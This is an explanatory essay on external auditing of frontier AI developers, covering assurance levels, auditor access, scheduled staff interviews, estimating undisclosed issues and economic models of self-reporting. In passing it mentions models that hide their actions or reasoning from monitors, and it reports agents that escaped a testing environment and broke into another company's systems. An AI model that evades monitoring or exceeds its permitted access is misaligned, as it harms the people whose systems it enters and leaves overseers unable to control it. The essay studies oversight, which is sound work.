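# External auditing of frontier AI developers and what they disclose to auditors

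## What external auditors of AI developers do

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An external auditor is an outside body that uses non-public information to check what such a company claims and does about safety. The company holds nearly everything the auditor needs, so the auditor depends on what the company and its staff disclose.

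Disclosure means giving information to the auditor, and publication is the separate step in which the auditor releases information to the public. A developer can disclose a great deal to an auditor and still forbid it to publish, as happened in some of the earliest tests. Both terms refer here to safety-relevant information, meaning facts that would change a competent reader's estimate of the risk from a developer's models or practices.

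### What the developer knows

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a portfolio of systems behind the one or two products the public sees: versions saved at different points in training, research models, preview builds for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product has. A developer may use a risky system only inside the company, and auditors who test only public products will not find it.

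A developer also has records of what went into the training data and how much computing power each training run used. It has logs of what its systems did, dashboards that track their behaviour, and reports on incidents that never reached the news. Its approval emails and escalation threads show who objected to a release and what came of the objection. The developer has good reason to keep some of this private, since a detailed account of a safeguard would help people get round it.

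The judgement of the staff is harder to get at, because much of it is never written down. An engineer may think, for example, that the team reading the alerts is too small, or that a key test used the wrong version of a model. Brundage and colleagues therefore list interviews, attendance at meetings and casual conversations with employees among the kinds of access an auditor might have. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily" (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026).

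### One claim, and who could check it

An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, that works through a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Suppose a developer says it adequately monitors the agents it uses internally. Who could tell whether this is true?

An evaluator could put the model in a mock-up of the company's systems to test whether it tries to hide its actions and how often a monitor catches it. The results would be useful, but they wouldn't show whether the company's real monitor covers agents that engineers launched recently, or whether anyone reads its alerts. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of treating an accurate test of one part as a verdict on the whole company.

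The developer's own internal audit team could, in principle, see everything, including the number of agents, the logs and the unread alerts. But the developer pays the team's salaries and decides what happens to its findings. Independence here means having no financial, employment or other ties that would give the auditor a reason to please the developer, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that internal audit does not meet that standard.

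A government inspector has no such tie and, where the law allows, can demand records and punish a refusal. But Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and retain people who understand frontier systems, and to keep up with the pace of change. They also dislike one institution holding all oversight power, and prefer private auditors under public supervision, roughly as in finance.

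To assess whether a developer adequately monitors the AI agents it uses internally, an external auditor would ask for a list of every internal agent deployment and compare it with the computing records to find any that are missing. It would sample the logs, trace a few alerts to the people who closed them, and ask those people what happens when alerts pile up. It would also need a standard for what counts as adequate, which could come from the company's own policy, the law, or good industry practice.

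Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party *verification* of a developer's safety and security claims, together with *evaluation* of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification determines whether a specific statement is true, such as a claim that every agent session passes through the monitor. Evaluation is needed because a company could otherwise pass by making only weak claims, such as "we thought about safety", that are easy to verify. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

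The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, uses a looser notion of external assessment. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outside assessors three jobs: confirming the developer's tests, testing the model with their own methods, and supplying expertise or extra staff when the internal team runs short. Only the first two check the developer. The third may well improve safety, but it should not be called an audit.

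### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much they rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and the monitoring claim illustrates how much assurance each level would provide.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit examines one system over a few weeks or months. The auditor queries several versions of the model through an API, the interface software uses to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. It can read the model's chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers) and switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The company provides a staff chart, interviews with a few key people about who reports to whom, and written representations (formal statements by the company that something is true). The auditor takes these largely at face value. It could read the monitoring policy and notice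 an obvious gap, but it mostly can't tell whether anyone follows the policy or find anything the company has decided to hide.

At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the auditor spends months on the audit and bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It sees part of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated its computing power, minutes of governance decisions, and information on past incidents. It interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product. It also reruns some of the company's internal tests and checks that the model under audit is the one the company deploys. An auditor with this access could discover that some agent sessions never reach the monitor. It would still have to assume that the areas it sampled resemble those it did not, and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

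AAL-3, high assurance, is a multi-year engagement in which the auditor has full access to every model and authority to examine any system, process or decision. The auditor can interview all relevant staff, follow internal communications about safety, and review major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the developer pays for the audit. The auditor should detect a new fleet of agents running outside the monitor while it is still running, and most attempts at concealment should fail. Tampering with the auditor's monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties could still defeat the audit.

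AAL-4 is based on the assumption that the company will cheat if it can. It is modeled on arms control, and its intended uses include checking an agreement between the United States and China. Hardware would provide cryptographic proof of its identity and configuration, and logs would reveal any alteration. Several independently chosen teams would have full access, with unannounced inspections, interviews at short notice and bounties for whistleblowers. No such regime exists yet, but it would make an undeclared cluster of unmonitored agents very hard to keep secret.

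The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs about $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the upper two levels several million dollars a year, all "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and counted a review of an Anthropic risk report by the non-profit METR among the first examples. It considered AAL-2 possible by the middle of that year if companies invested in it, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, or hope to, which gives them an interest in demand for it but does not make the scheme wrong.

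The developer's candour matters most at the bottom of the scheme, which is where practice stood when the scheme was written, because the auditor there is least able to check what the developer says. Access, duration, contact with staff and independence all increase together from one level to the next, so the levels alone cannot show which of these gets auditors the information.

### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

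The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but leaves the word vague. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combines the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which adds to the one before.

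| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries and outputs; versions from different stages of training; a version without training to refuse; chain of thought; safety classifiers on or off | System prompt; risky topics in the training data; the company's assertions about its own test results; safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
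| AL2, "grey-box" | Adds further training on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each word of output; the classifiers' responses | Adds settings for tools and data access; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Adds the model's internal states and training signals; direct inspection of the classifiers | Adds contents of datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

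Charnock and colleagues match one level to each of the Code's three standards of appropriateness: AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They grant that the Code allows other readings. The column on time is furthest from practice. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week.

The levels in the table are for testing what a model can do, and none of them includes interviews with staff. An evaluator at AL3 could read the company's transcripts and inspect its classifiers directly, but would still have no agreed way to ask night-shift staff whether anyone looks at the alerts. AAL-2 is more useful for checking the monitoring claim, even though it gives less access to the model.

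Auditors may sometimes benefit more from additional queries or computing power than from deeper access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors, varying how far into the target model each network could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access did in estimating how differently a simple classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive in catching a developer who passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, the first step into the model's hidden layers was the one that mattered. Because the study used simulated auditors working on models, it doesn't measure the value of interviews or incident logs. Its results do suggest that a right to "more access"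 is too vague a request, because the access an auditor needs depends on the task.

### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had submitted its models to independent evaluators. METR, which had worked on both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote that nobody should say it had audited either model and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of this work. METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. OpenAI had not let METR fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) or given it the final version.

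Governments then began testing models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found problems that the developers later fixed. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic asked governments to help measure security risks, including through third-party evaluators. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards.

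Even so, Brundage and colleagues reported at the end of 2025 that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, that developers negotiated each contract privately, and that each assessment covered a single point in time. They knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block a dangerous model. That summer, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that three researchers conducted the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven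 questions agreed in advance.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to confirm that it did. Such embedded auditors work within the developer for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's. Krywko reports that under the plan, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

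The plan answers Chiodo's complaint about documents, since an embedded auditor works alongside the staff who have the relevant knowledge, but he was still scornful of it. He said auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

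### Who the auditors are

Probably a few hundred people work full-time on testing the safety of frontier AI. METR, which studies what models can do on their own, has between 21 and 50 staff, by the estimate of Brundage and colleagues. Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deception by models, has 15 to 20. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and Transluce in methods for examining the inside of a model. The UK AI Security Institute is the largest of these organisations, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has substantially less. Philanthropy pays for some of the work, and the developers pay for some of the rest.

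AI developers have far more staff, computing power and specialised tools than their external auditors. Chiodo says an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. An organisation of 20 people cannot come close to doing this alone. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Auditors this small cannot read everything, so they have to rely on someone inside the company to tell them where to look.

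## What scheduled contact is, and why it might raise disclosure

An insider can tell an auditor where to look in four ways: by handing over documents on request, by answering questions in writing, by answering them in an interview, or by bringing up something the auditor didn't ask about. Regular meetings are unlikely to affect all four equally, since an auditor can request documents by email but has to rely on the insider to mention things it doesn't know exist.

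### Four kinds of disclosure

The main advantage of documents is that someone wrote them before the auditor arrived, and for another purpose. If a developer says it adequately monitors its internal AI agents, the relevant documents would include the monitoring policy, the alert log and the staff rota. It is hard to rewrite a year of logs without leaving traces. But the auditor has to know or guess that a document exists before asking for it, and the document contains only what somebody thought worth writing down.

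A written answer is the company's agreed position. The auditor can hold the company to it later, which gives the company a reason to be accurate but also a reason to be vague. The answer may be wrong even if nobody is lying. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its model's chain of thought (such pressure might teach a model to hide its reasoning). When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

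In an interview, the auditor can ask follow-up questions immediately. The auditor also hears individual people's views instead of the company's, so it can compare what several people remember about the same event.

An auditor can learn of a problem it has not imagined only if staff volunteer the facts. An engineer might mention at the end of an unrelated meeting that new agents have been running unmonitored since Tuesday. Auditors can also ask for such facts with a catch-all question. METR, for example, asked Anthropic to confirm that it was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. A company that confirms this can't later say that nobody asked. But the question works only if someone at the company recognises which facts are essential.

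In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) discuss reviews of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. They sort an auditor's sources by what they reveal about the company. Structural sources, such as organisation charts, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports, show how it turns those intentions into routines. Operational sources, which include staff interviews, show whether staff follow the routines, and technical sources include the code and the monitoring systems themselves. The most minimal review they suggest uses only structural sources. For the monitoring claim, that would mean reading an organisation chart that lists a monitoring function. The next most ambitious review adds interviews.

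Disclosure has so far meant giving information to the auditor, but that definition is hard to apply in some cases. Suppose a developer answers a request about monitoring with 500 files, and one of them is a rota with nobody assigned to read alerts between midnight and eight. If nothing marks that file as important, it is unclear whether the developer has disclosed the gap in monitoring.

Literally, it has, since the auditor now holds the rota. But if the files average 50 pages, there are 25,000 pages in total, and two auditors with 20 working days would each have to read 625 pages a day. An AI model could search the files much faster, and it would probably find the rota if the auditor asked who works nights. But it might well not flag the rota unprompted, because an empty column is alarming only to someone who knows that engineers leave agents running overnight.

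It seems better to say that the developer has given the auditor *access* to the fact without disclosing it. A fact is disclosed when the auditor has it in a form that lets a competent person see, in the time available, that it matters. An auditor who finds the gap in the rota unaided has discovered it, and this is not evidence that the developer was candid. The gap is undisclosed whether someone buried the rota on purpose or nobody at the company had noticed the empty column. A covering note that said "see file 312, we have no night cover" or one sentence at a meeting would have disclosed it.

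### Six forms of contact

Scheduled contact means meetings, interviews or reviews between auditor and developer that recur by prior agreement, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Several similar arrangements exist, and some may work better for particular purposes.

| Form of contact | What sets it off | What the auditor gets | Scheduled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meetings | A date, such as the first Monday of the month | Conversation with the same people over time | Yes |
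| Periodic reviews | A date, often once a year | Documents, answers and interviews in one block | Yes |
| Embedded staff | A standing agreement | Daily conversation, and whatever they overhear | Yes, in its most intense form |
| Continuous data feeds | Nothing, since the data flow all the time | Logs and measurements, with nobody to question | No |
| Contact after an incident | Something going wrong | An account of one event | No |
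| Unannounced visits | The auditor's own choice of day | A look at an ordinary day | No |

Unannounced visits are hard to classify, because a developer may well agree to them in advance but does not know the date. Its staff therefore cannot tidy up beforehand or make sure that the person who can answer the auditor's questions is there. A continuous data feed also requires prior agreement, but it involves no conversation. It could show that alerts doubled in March but not why, which would still be very useful to an auditor who could ask about the increase at a meeting in April.

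When an auditor talks to staff after an incident, they may be frightened and the company's lawyers are paying attention. Staff may talk more openly if they have already met the auditor several times when nothing was wrong. This is one of the more appealing arguments for scheduled meetings, although it would be difficult to prove.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and automated monitoring of things that can change overnight, such as a system's configuration. They also want each finding to include the conditions under which it lapses, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

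Homewood and colleagues distinguish reviews that happen ad hoc, at set times, or after particular events, and suggest a review every 12 months for both of their fuller versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed Claude Sonnet 4 within the same year, so an annual review could easily arrive after the model that most needed it had been replaced. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets out a plan to periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company, looking at the company as a whole and drawing partly on information METR requests. The plan covers what METR would assess but not how often its staff would talk to the company's.

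### Regular interviews with AI company staff

The proposal closest to scheduled contact comes from work on treaties. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider how countries could check compliance with an agreement that, for example, forbids training runs above a set amount of computing power. One of their ten methods is to protect and reward whistleblowers, but a determined cheat may physically or digitally stop employees from contacting the inspectors. As a possible remedy, they suggest that inspectors talk to employees regularly and in person, for instance in semi-structured interviews. They credit the suggestion to the researcher Mauricio Baker and cite another 2024 paper led by Wasil. Their method for inspecting AI developers also includes interviews, along with checks of documents, training records and possibly code.

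An employee who approaches an inspector singles herself out, and her manager will want to know why. If every researcher instead spends 50 minutes with an inspector each quarter, her manager learns nothing from the fact that she met with one.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies how federal agencies work, divides interviews into structured, unstructured and semi-structured. In a structured interview, everyone gets the same closed questions. An unstructured interview follows no set course. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same core questions but can follow up. The semi-structured format suits an auditor quite well, because the core questions let the auditor compare answers across people and months, and the follow-ups can bring out facts that those questions don't cover.

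*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some idea of what scheduled contact with AI staff looks like. It is based on interviews with researchers in August and September 2025, several of whom worked at frontier developers at the time. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and had three parts, the last of them about risks and governance. Interviewers began by explaining how they would protect the participant's anonymity. So people at these companies will talk, at least about their opinions and when no release depends on the answers. An auditor would find it harder to promise anonymity, because the company will often know who had the meeting. Seeing 200 employees for 50 minutes four times a year would also take about 667 hours, excluding write-ups, a serious commitment for an organisation of 20 people.

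*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also recommends regular in-person contact between employees and inspectors to counter the suppression of whistleblowers, and adds that employees might unintentionally reveal a violation in an interview. It cautions that regular interviews need the inspected party's cooperation and could leak sensitive information. To limit leaks, it suggests asking only a narrow range of questions that both sides have agreed on.

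Limiting interviews to an agreed scope suits a treaty better than an audit. A treaty inspector checking whether a forbidden training run took place can use a short list of questions. An auditor also hopes engineers will mention problems that nobody knew to put on the list, such as unmonitored agents. A developer may have a good reason to insist on an agreed scope, but doing so defeats much of the purpose of the interviews.

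Arms control offers a precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes. Staff may still lie, and the same paper says better lie detection would make interviews more credible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence among the ways to look for secret AI projects, but says it is unclear how effective any of them would be.

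Auditors have an easier task in one respect: the treaty proposals are designed for an opponent who is hiding a flagrant violation, but much of what an auditor wants to know is probably not secret. An engineer who thinks the alert team is too small, for example, may never have had anyone to tell.

### The argument in five premises

For scheduled contact to raise disclosure, something like the following has to hold. Each premise comes with the main objection to it.

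1. Staff know material things that requested records do not show. *Objection:* with good enough logs and good enough search tools, an auditor might not need to ask anyone.
2. Contact makes telling pay, because a developer that will see the auditor again next month has something to lose by hiding what the auditor may find later. *Objection:* telling can cost more than hiding, for instance if it delays a release.
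3. Repeated contact builds trust, meaning a willingness to rely on someone who could do you harm, and trust brings out more. *Objection:* staff may come to trust an auditor because it never acts on what they tell it.
4. Familiarity and advance notice do not cancel the gain. *Objection:* an auditor who has become a friend may stop checking, and a company that knows the date can prepare for it.
5. Staff are free to speak. *Objection:* people with confidentiality agreements and careers to protect may keep quiet however pleasant the auditor is.

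The argument depends on some of these more than on others. If requested records already show everything that matters, contact adds little. If staff are not free to speak, the auditor will only hear them repeat the company's position. But incentives and trust are separate mechanisms, and either might be enough alone. A developer could tell the truth to an auditor it dislikes because lying is too risky, and an engineer could tell an auditor she likes about the missing night cover even though she gains nothing by it.

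The two mechanisms also predict different patterns. If developers disclose more because of incentives, disclosure should jump as soon as they learn that the auditor is coming back, and it should depend heavily on how likely the auditor is to find out anyway. If they disclose more because they trust the auditor, disclosure should climb over several meetings and fall when the auditor sends someone new. Replacing the auditor's staff every year would therefore do a good deal of harm if trust is the main mechanism, but little if incentives are.

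Some evidence suggests that staff know things worth hearing. The chipmaker NVIDIA says in its safety framework that formal tests supply numbers, while interviews with engineers reveal their "intuitive understandings" and early warning signs of risk (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report on significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. However, a concern does not always reflect a material fact, since a worried engineer may know about a particular hole in the safeguards or may just have a bad feeling about the pace of the work.

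Homewood and colleagues cite earlier research on reviews, which found that employees may reveal compliance problems to an outside reviewer that they had not shared with senior management. If so, asking management would not uncover those problems, even if it answered honestly, because it does not know about them. But Homewood and colleagues also list self-censorship by employees among the obstacles a review will face, and it is hard to predict which tendency will be stronger at a given company.

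### Measuring disclosure

Suppose a developer starts monthly meetings and the auditor hears of 25 issues that year, up from 15 the year before. The developer may have become more open, or it may just have had more problems. The count could also fall while candour improved. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to improve their performance when they expect an audit, so successful meetings might leave less to report. The auditor needs to know the share of issues that reach it, which requires estimating how many it has not seen.

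Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An auditor could estimate the number of issues at a developer in a similar way, treating documents as one catch and interviews as the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor finds 20 issues in documents and 15 in interviews, with 10 appearing in both.

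Of the 15 issues that came up in interviews, the documents also showed 10, which is two-thirds. If the documents show two-thirds of *all* issues, and they show 20, there must be 30 altogether. With *a* issues in the documents, *b* in the interviews and *m* in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The auditor has seen 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different issues, or about 83% of the estimated 30, so about five remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the overlap had been 8 instead of 10, the formula would have given a total of 37.5, and an overlap of 12 would have given 25.

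The estimate is also likely to be too low. The formula assumes that whether an issue appears in the documents has no bearing on whether it comes up in interviews. Suppose the company keeps ten more issues out of the files and tells its staff not to mention them. The true total is then 40, but the formula still gives 30, because issues missing from both the documents and the interviews don't change any of the three counts.

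The same thing can happen even if nobody conceals anything. Let the true total be 40 again, made up of 20 notorious issues and 20 obscure ones:

| | Notorious issues (20) | Obscure issues (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents show | 80%, or 16 | 20%, or 4 | 20 |
| Interviews show | 60%, or 12 | 15%, or 3 | 15 |
| Both show | 9.6 | 0.6 | about 10 |

These are the same totals as before, so the auditor will again conclude that it is missing five issues, when it is actually missing 15. Well-known issues turn up in both of the auditor's channels, which inflates the overlap and makes the channels look more thorough than they are.

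An auditor's method can also bias the estimate. If the auditor reads the files first and uses the interviews to look for what they left out, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high. If it uses the interviews to confirm what it read, the estimate comes out too low. Having separate teams read the files and conduct the interviews, without sharing findings until the end, would avoid both errors. METR did something similar when it asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's written answers. It had completed one such interview by the time it published and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview is useful as a check but provides far too little data for an estimate.

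A simple count also gives a missing night shift the same weight as an out-of-date phone list. The auditor should sort issues by severity and make a separate estimate for the serious ones, though that estimate will be even rougher because there will be fewer of them.

### A fair test

Even a good estimate of the share would not show that the meetings had raised it, because a developer that agrees to monthly meetings is probably already more open than most. The standard solution is to assign the meetings at random.

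There are too few frontier developers to randomise between companies, so the test would have to run inside one. At a developer with 40 teams, 20 chosen at random would meet the auditor every month for a year. The other 20 would get the same number of auditor hours in a single review at the end, so that the test doesn't just compare more auditing with less. A developer might prefer a version in which every team eventually gets the meetings and only the starting dates are random. The auditor could then compare teams that have started with teams still waiting, although their auditor hours would no longer be equal.

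To score the result, the auditor needs a list of facts it already knows from another source, such as computing records, incident logs or a former employee. It then measures the share of those facts that each group of teams discloses before the auditor raises them. The people who hold the meetings should not know which facts are on the list, or they will steer the conversation towards them. The developer should not know either, because it could then disclose those facts and withhold others.

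The list will be a biased sample, because most facts that an auditor can learn from another source have left a trace somewhere, while the case for contact rests largely on things that people know but that have left no trace. Former employees could supply a few of those. Teams also talk to each other. If an engineer who has met the auditor tells a colleague in the comparison group that it was fine, that group may disclose more as well, and the test would then understate the effect of contact.

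Sample size is probably the worst problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disclosure from 50% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need roughly 90 known facts in each group. It would need more in practice, because facts from the same team tend to come out together or not at all. No auditor is likely to know 180 material facts about one developer before it starts. A first trial would have to include minor facts, such as late test reports and unrevoked permissions, and assume that teams that are candid about small things are also candid about large ones.

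## When a developer gains by telling an auditor

Until someone runs such a trial, the argument that contact makes disclosure worthwhile for developers has to start from economic theory. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when people volunteer bad news. Their models are about salesmen, polluters and companies selling shares, so they can't predict how much an AI developer will tell its auditor, but they can show what that depends on. Some of the results raise problems for scheduled contact.

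### A simple reporting rule

Let *S* be the cost to a developer of reporting a bad finding, *q* the chance that the auditor will find it anyway, and *C* the cost of being caught hiding it. A developer that cares about nothing else will report if

*S* < *q* × *C*

To take an example with invented numbers, a developer might find that nobody reads its monitor's alerts at night. If it tells the auditor, it has to hire night staff before its next release, which delays the release by three weeks. If it hides the gap and the auditor finds out, the auditor will recheck everything else the developer said, which delays the release by ten weeks.

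| Situation | *S* | *q* | *C* | *q* × *C* | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little contact | 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | Hides |
| Contact makes discovery likelier | 3 | 0.35 | 10 | 3.5 | Tells |
| Familiarity also softens the auditor | 3 | 0.35 | 8 | 2.8 | Hides |
| Little contact, but trust makes telling cheaper | 1.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | Tells |

A little contact is enough to raise *q* that far. If one visit has a 0.2 chance of exposing the gap, two visits have a chance of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, provided that the auditor looks at something new the second time. But familiarity can easily cancel the gain, as in the third row, where the auditor has become only a fifth more forgiving. In the last row, the auditor would probably never have found the gap, but the developer discloses it because it trusts the auditor to accept a temporary fix instead of holding up the release.

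The rule depends only on the ratio of *S* to *C*, so a promise of confidentiality changes the developer's choice only if it changes that ratio. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four approaches to publication, ranging from no public mention of a review to a detailed report. Complete secrecy reduces the harm to the developer from admitting the missing night cover, but it also reduces the harm from being caught hiding it, because the public hears of neither. If secrecy halves both harms, the developer behaves exactly as before. An auditor would do better to promise discretion about problems the developer volunteers and keep the right to publish any the developer conceals.

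The rule also implies a serious limit on incentives, which work best on facts the auditor could nearly have found by itself. Suppose an engineer thinks the alert team is too small but has never written this down, and the auditor has a 2% chance of learning it some other way. Telling the auditor would be worth a three-week delay only if the company otherwise faced a penalty of more than 150 weeks. For knowledge that leaves no trace, lowering *S* is the only realistic option, so the case for contact depends more on trust.

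### Self-reporting to an enforcer

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives a version of this rule. In its model, an authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *s* on those it catches. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller penalty *r* and is not examined. People who have done the harmful act confess if and only if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*.

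The authority's best policy is to set *r* equal to *p* × *s*. With a penalty of 10 and a one-in-five chance of examination, it would charge 2 for a confession. The offender expects to pay 2 either way, so the harmful act is no more tempting, but the authority has fewer companies to examine. If 40 of 100 companies have broken a rule, an authority without self-reporting examines a fifth of all 100, which is 20. With self-reporting, the 40 confess and the authority examines a fifth of the other 60, which is 12. Confession can also limit the damage, since early word of a toxic spill gives people time to contain it.

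Kaplow and Shavell point out that American law on hazardous substances works somewhat like this. A company that fails to report a release can face fines or imprisonment on top of any penalty for the release itself. An external auditor of an AI developer usually cannot impose fines, and it controls only part of *S* and *C*. However, Kaplow and Shavell note that the same logic applies to private arrangements, such as an employer who punishes staff less if they admit to pilfering. An audit contract could therefore include similar terms.

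Such terms should penalise early confession much less than late confession. The discount needed is *s* × (1 − *p*), or 80% of the penalty when the chance of being caught is one in five. The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates, so a developer that mentions the missing night cover before the auditor has asked for the rota deserves more leniency than one that mentions it afterwards. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small to persuade people to confess.

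They also allow for examiners who look and still miss the violation. The chance of detection, *q*, is then the chance of an examination multiplied by the chance that the examiner recognises the violation. If an auditor has a 50% chance of looking at the night rota and a 40% chance of understanding it, *q* is 0.2. If several meetings teach the auditor enough about the company's systems to raise the second figure to 70%, *q* rises to 0.35, even though the auditor has looked at no extra files. This seems to be one of the better arguments for repeated contact, and it doesn't depend on the auditor and the company liking each other.

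Kaplow and Shavell suggest that so many offenders still keep quiet because the discount may be too small, because some people underestimate the risk or don't realise they have done anything wrong, and because others know their own chance of detection is unusually low. The last reason is a particular problem for auditors. A developer knows which of its problems are recorded in its logs and which are known only to its staff, so it can disclose only the recorded ones.

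Employees' incentives can also differ from their company's. The engineer who launched the unmonitored agents has her own *S*, *q* and *C*, and the auditor's promise of leniency to the company may do nothing for her. In Angelucci and Han's model of corporate crime, an authority deters more misconduct, without auditing more often, if it promises employees who report themselves a lighter penalty than they could expect if they stayed silent, even though the lighter penalty makes misconduct more tempting. If employees are indifferent to risk, full amnesty works best. When employers can monitor and report too, the authority runs separate schemes for the company and its staff.

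Theorists disagree about whether raising *C* leads to more disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 model by the accounting theorist Ronald Dye in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. The paper's own model predicts that higher damages make a firm switch earlier from selective to full disclosure. It also describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which firms disclose good news and very bad news but hide what lies between. These models assume investors who can sue, so Dye's result may not apply to an auditor who collects no damages. Hiding moderately bad news is still a concern, since a developer might report a catastrophe promptly but never mention that the alert team is two people short.

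Other sources of information can also help. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) finds that when concealment is costly, an additional informant helps the listener both by sharing information and by making the other informants more forthcoming, but that adding one can have perverse effects when disclosure is costly instead. The paper also cites work by Marinovic and Varas in which managers who face penalties for silence volunteer bad news before it can come out through another source.

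The date of the next meeting might have the same effect on a developer, but the timing of the release matters too. Once the model is out, the developer may lose only half a week by admitting to the missing night cover. If there is one meeting before the release, with a 0.2 chance of discovery, a developer that hides the gap until afterwards loses an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 weeks, compared with three weeks if it tells the auditor now. The auditor would eventually hear about the gap, but too late to affect the release.

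### When silence counts as bad news

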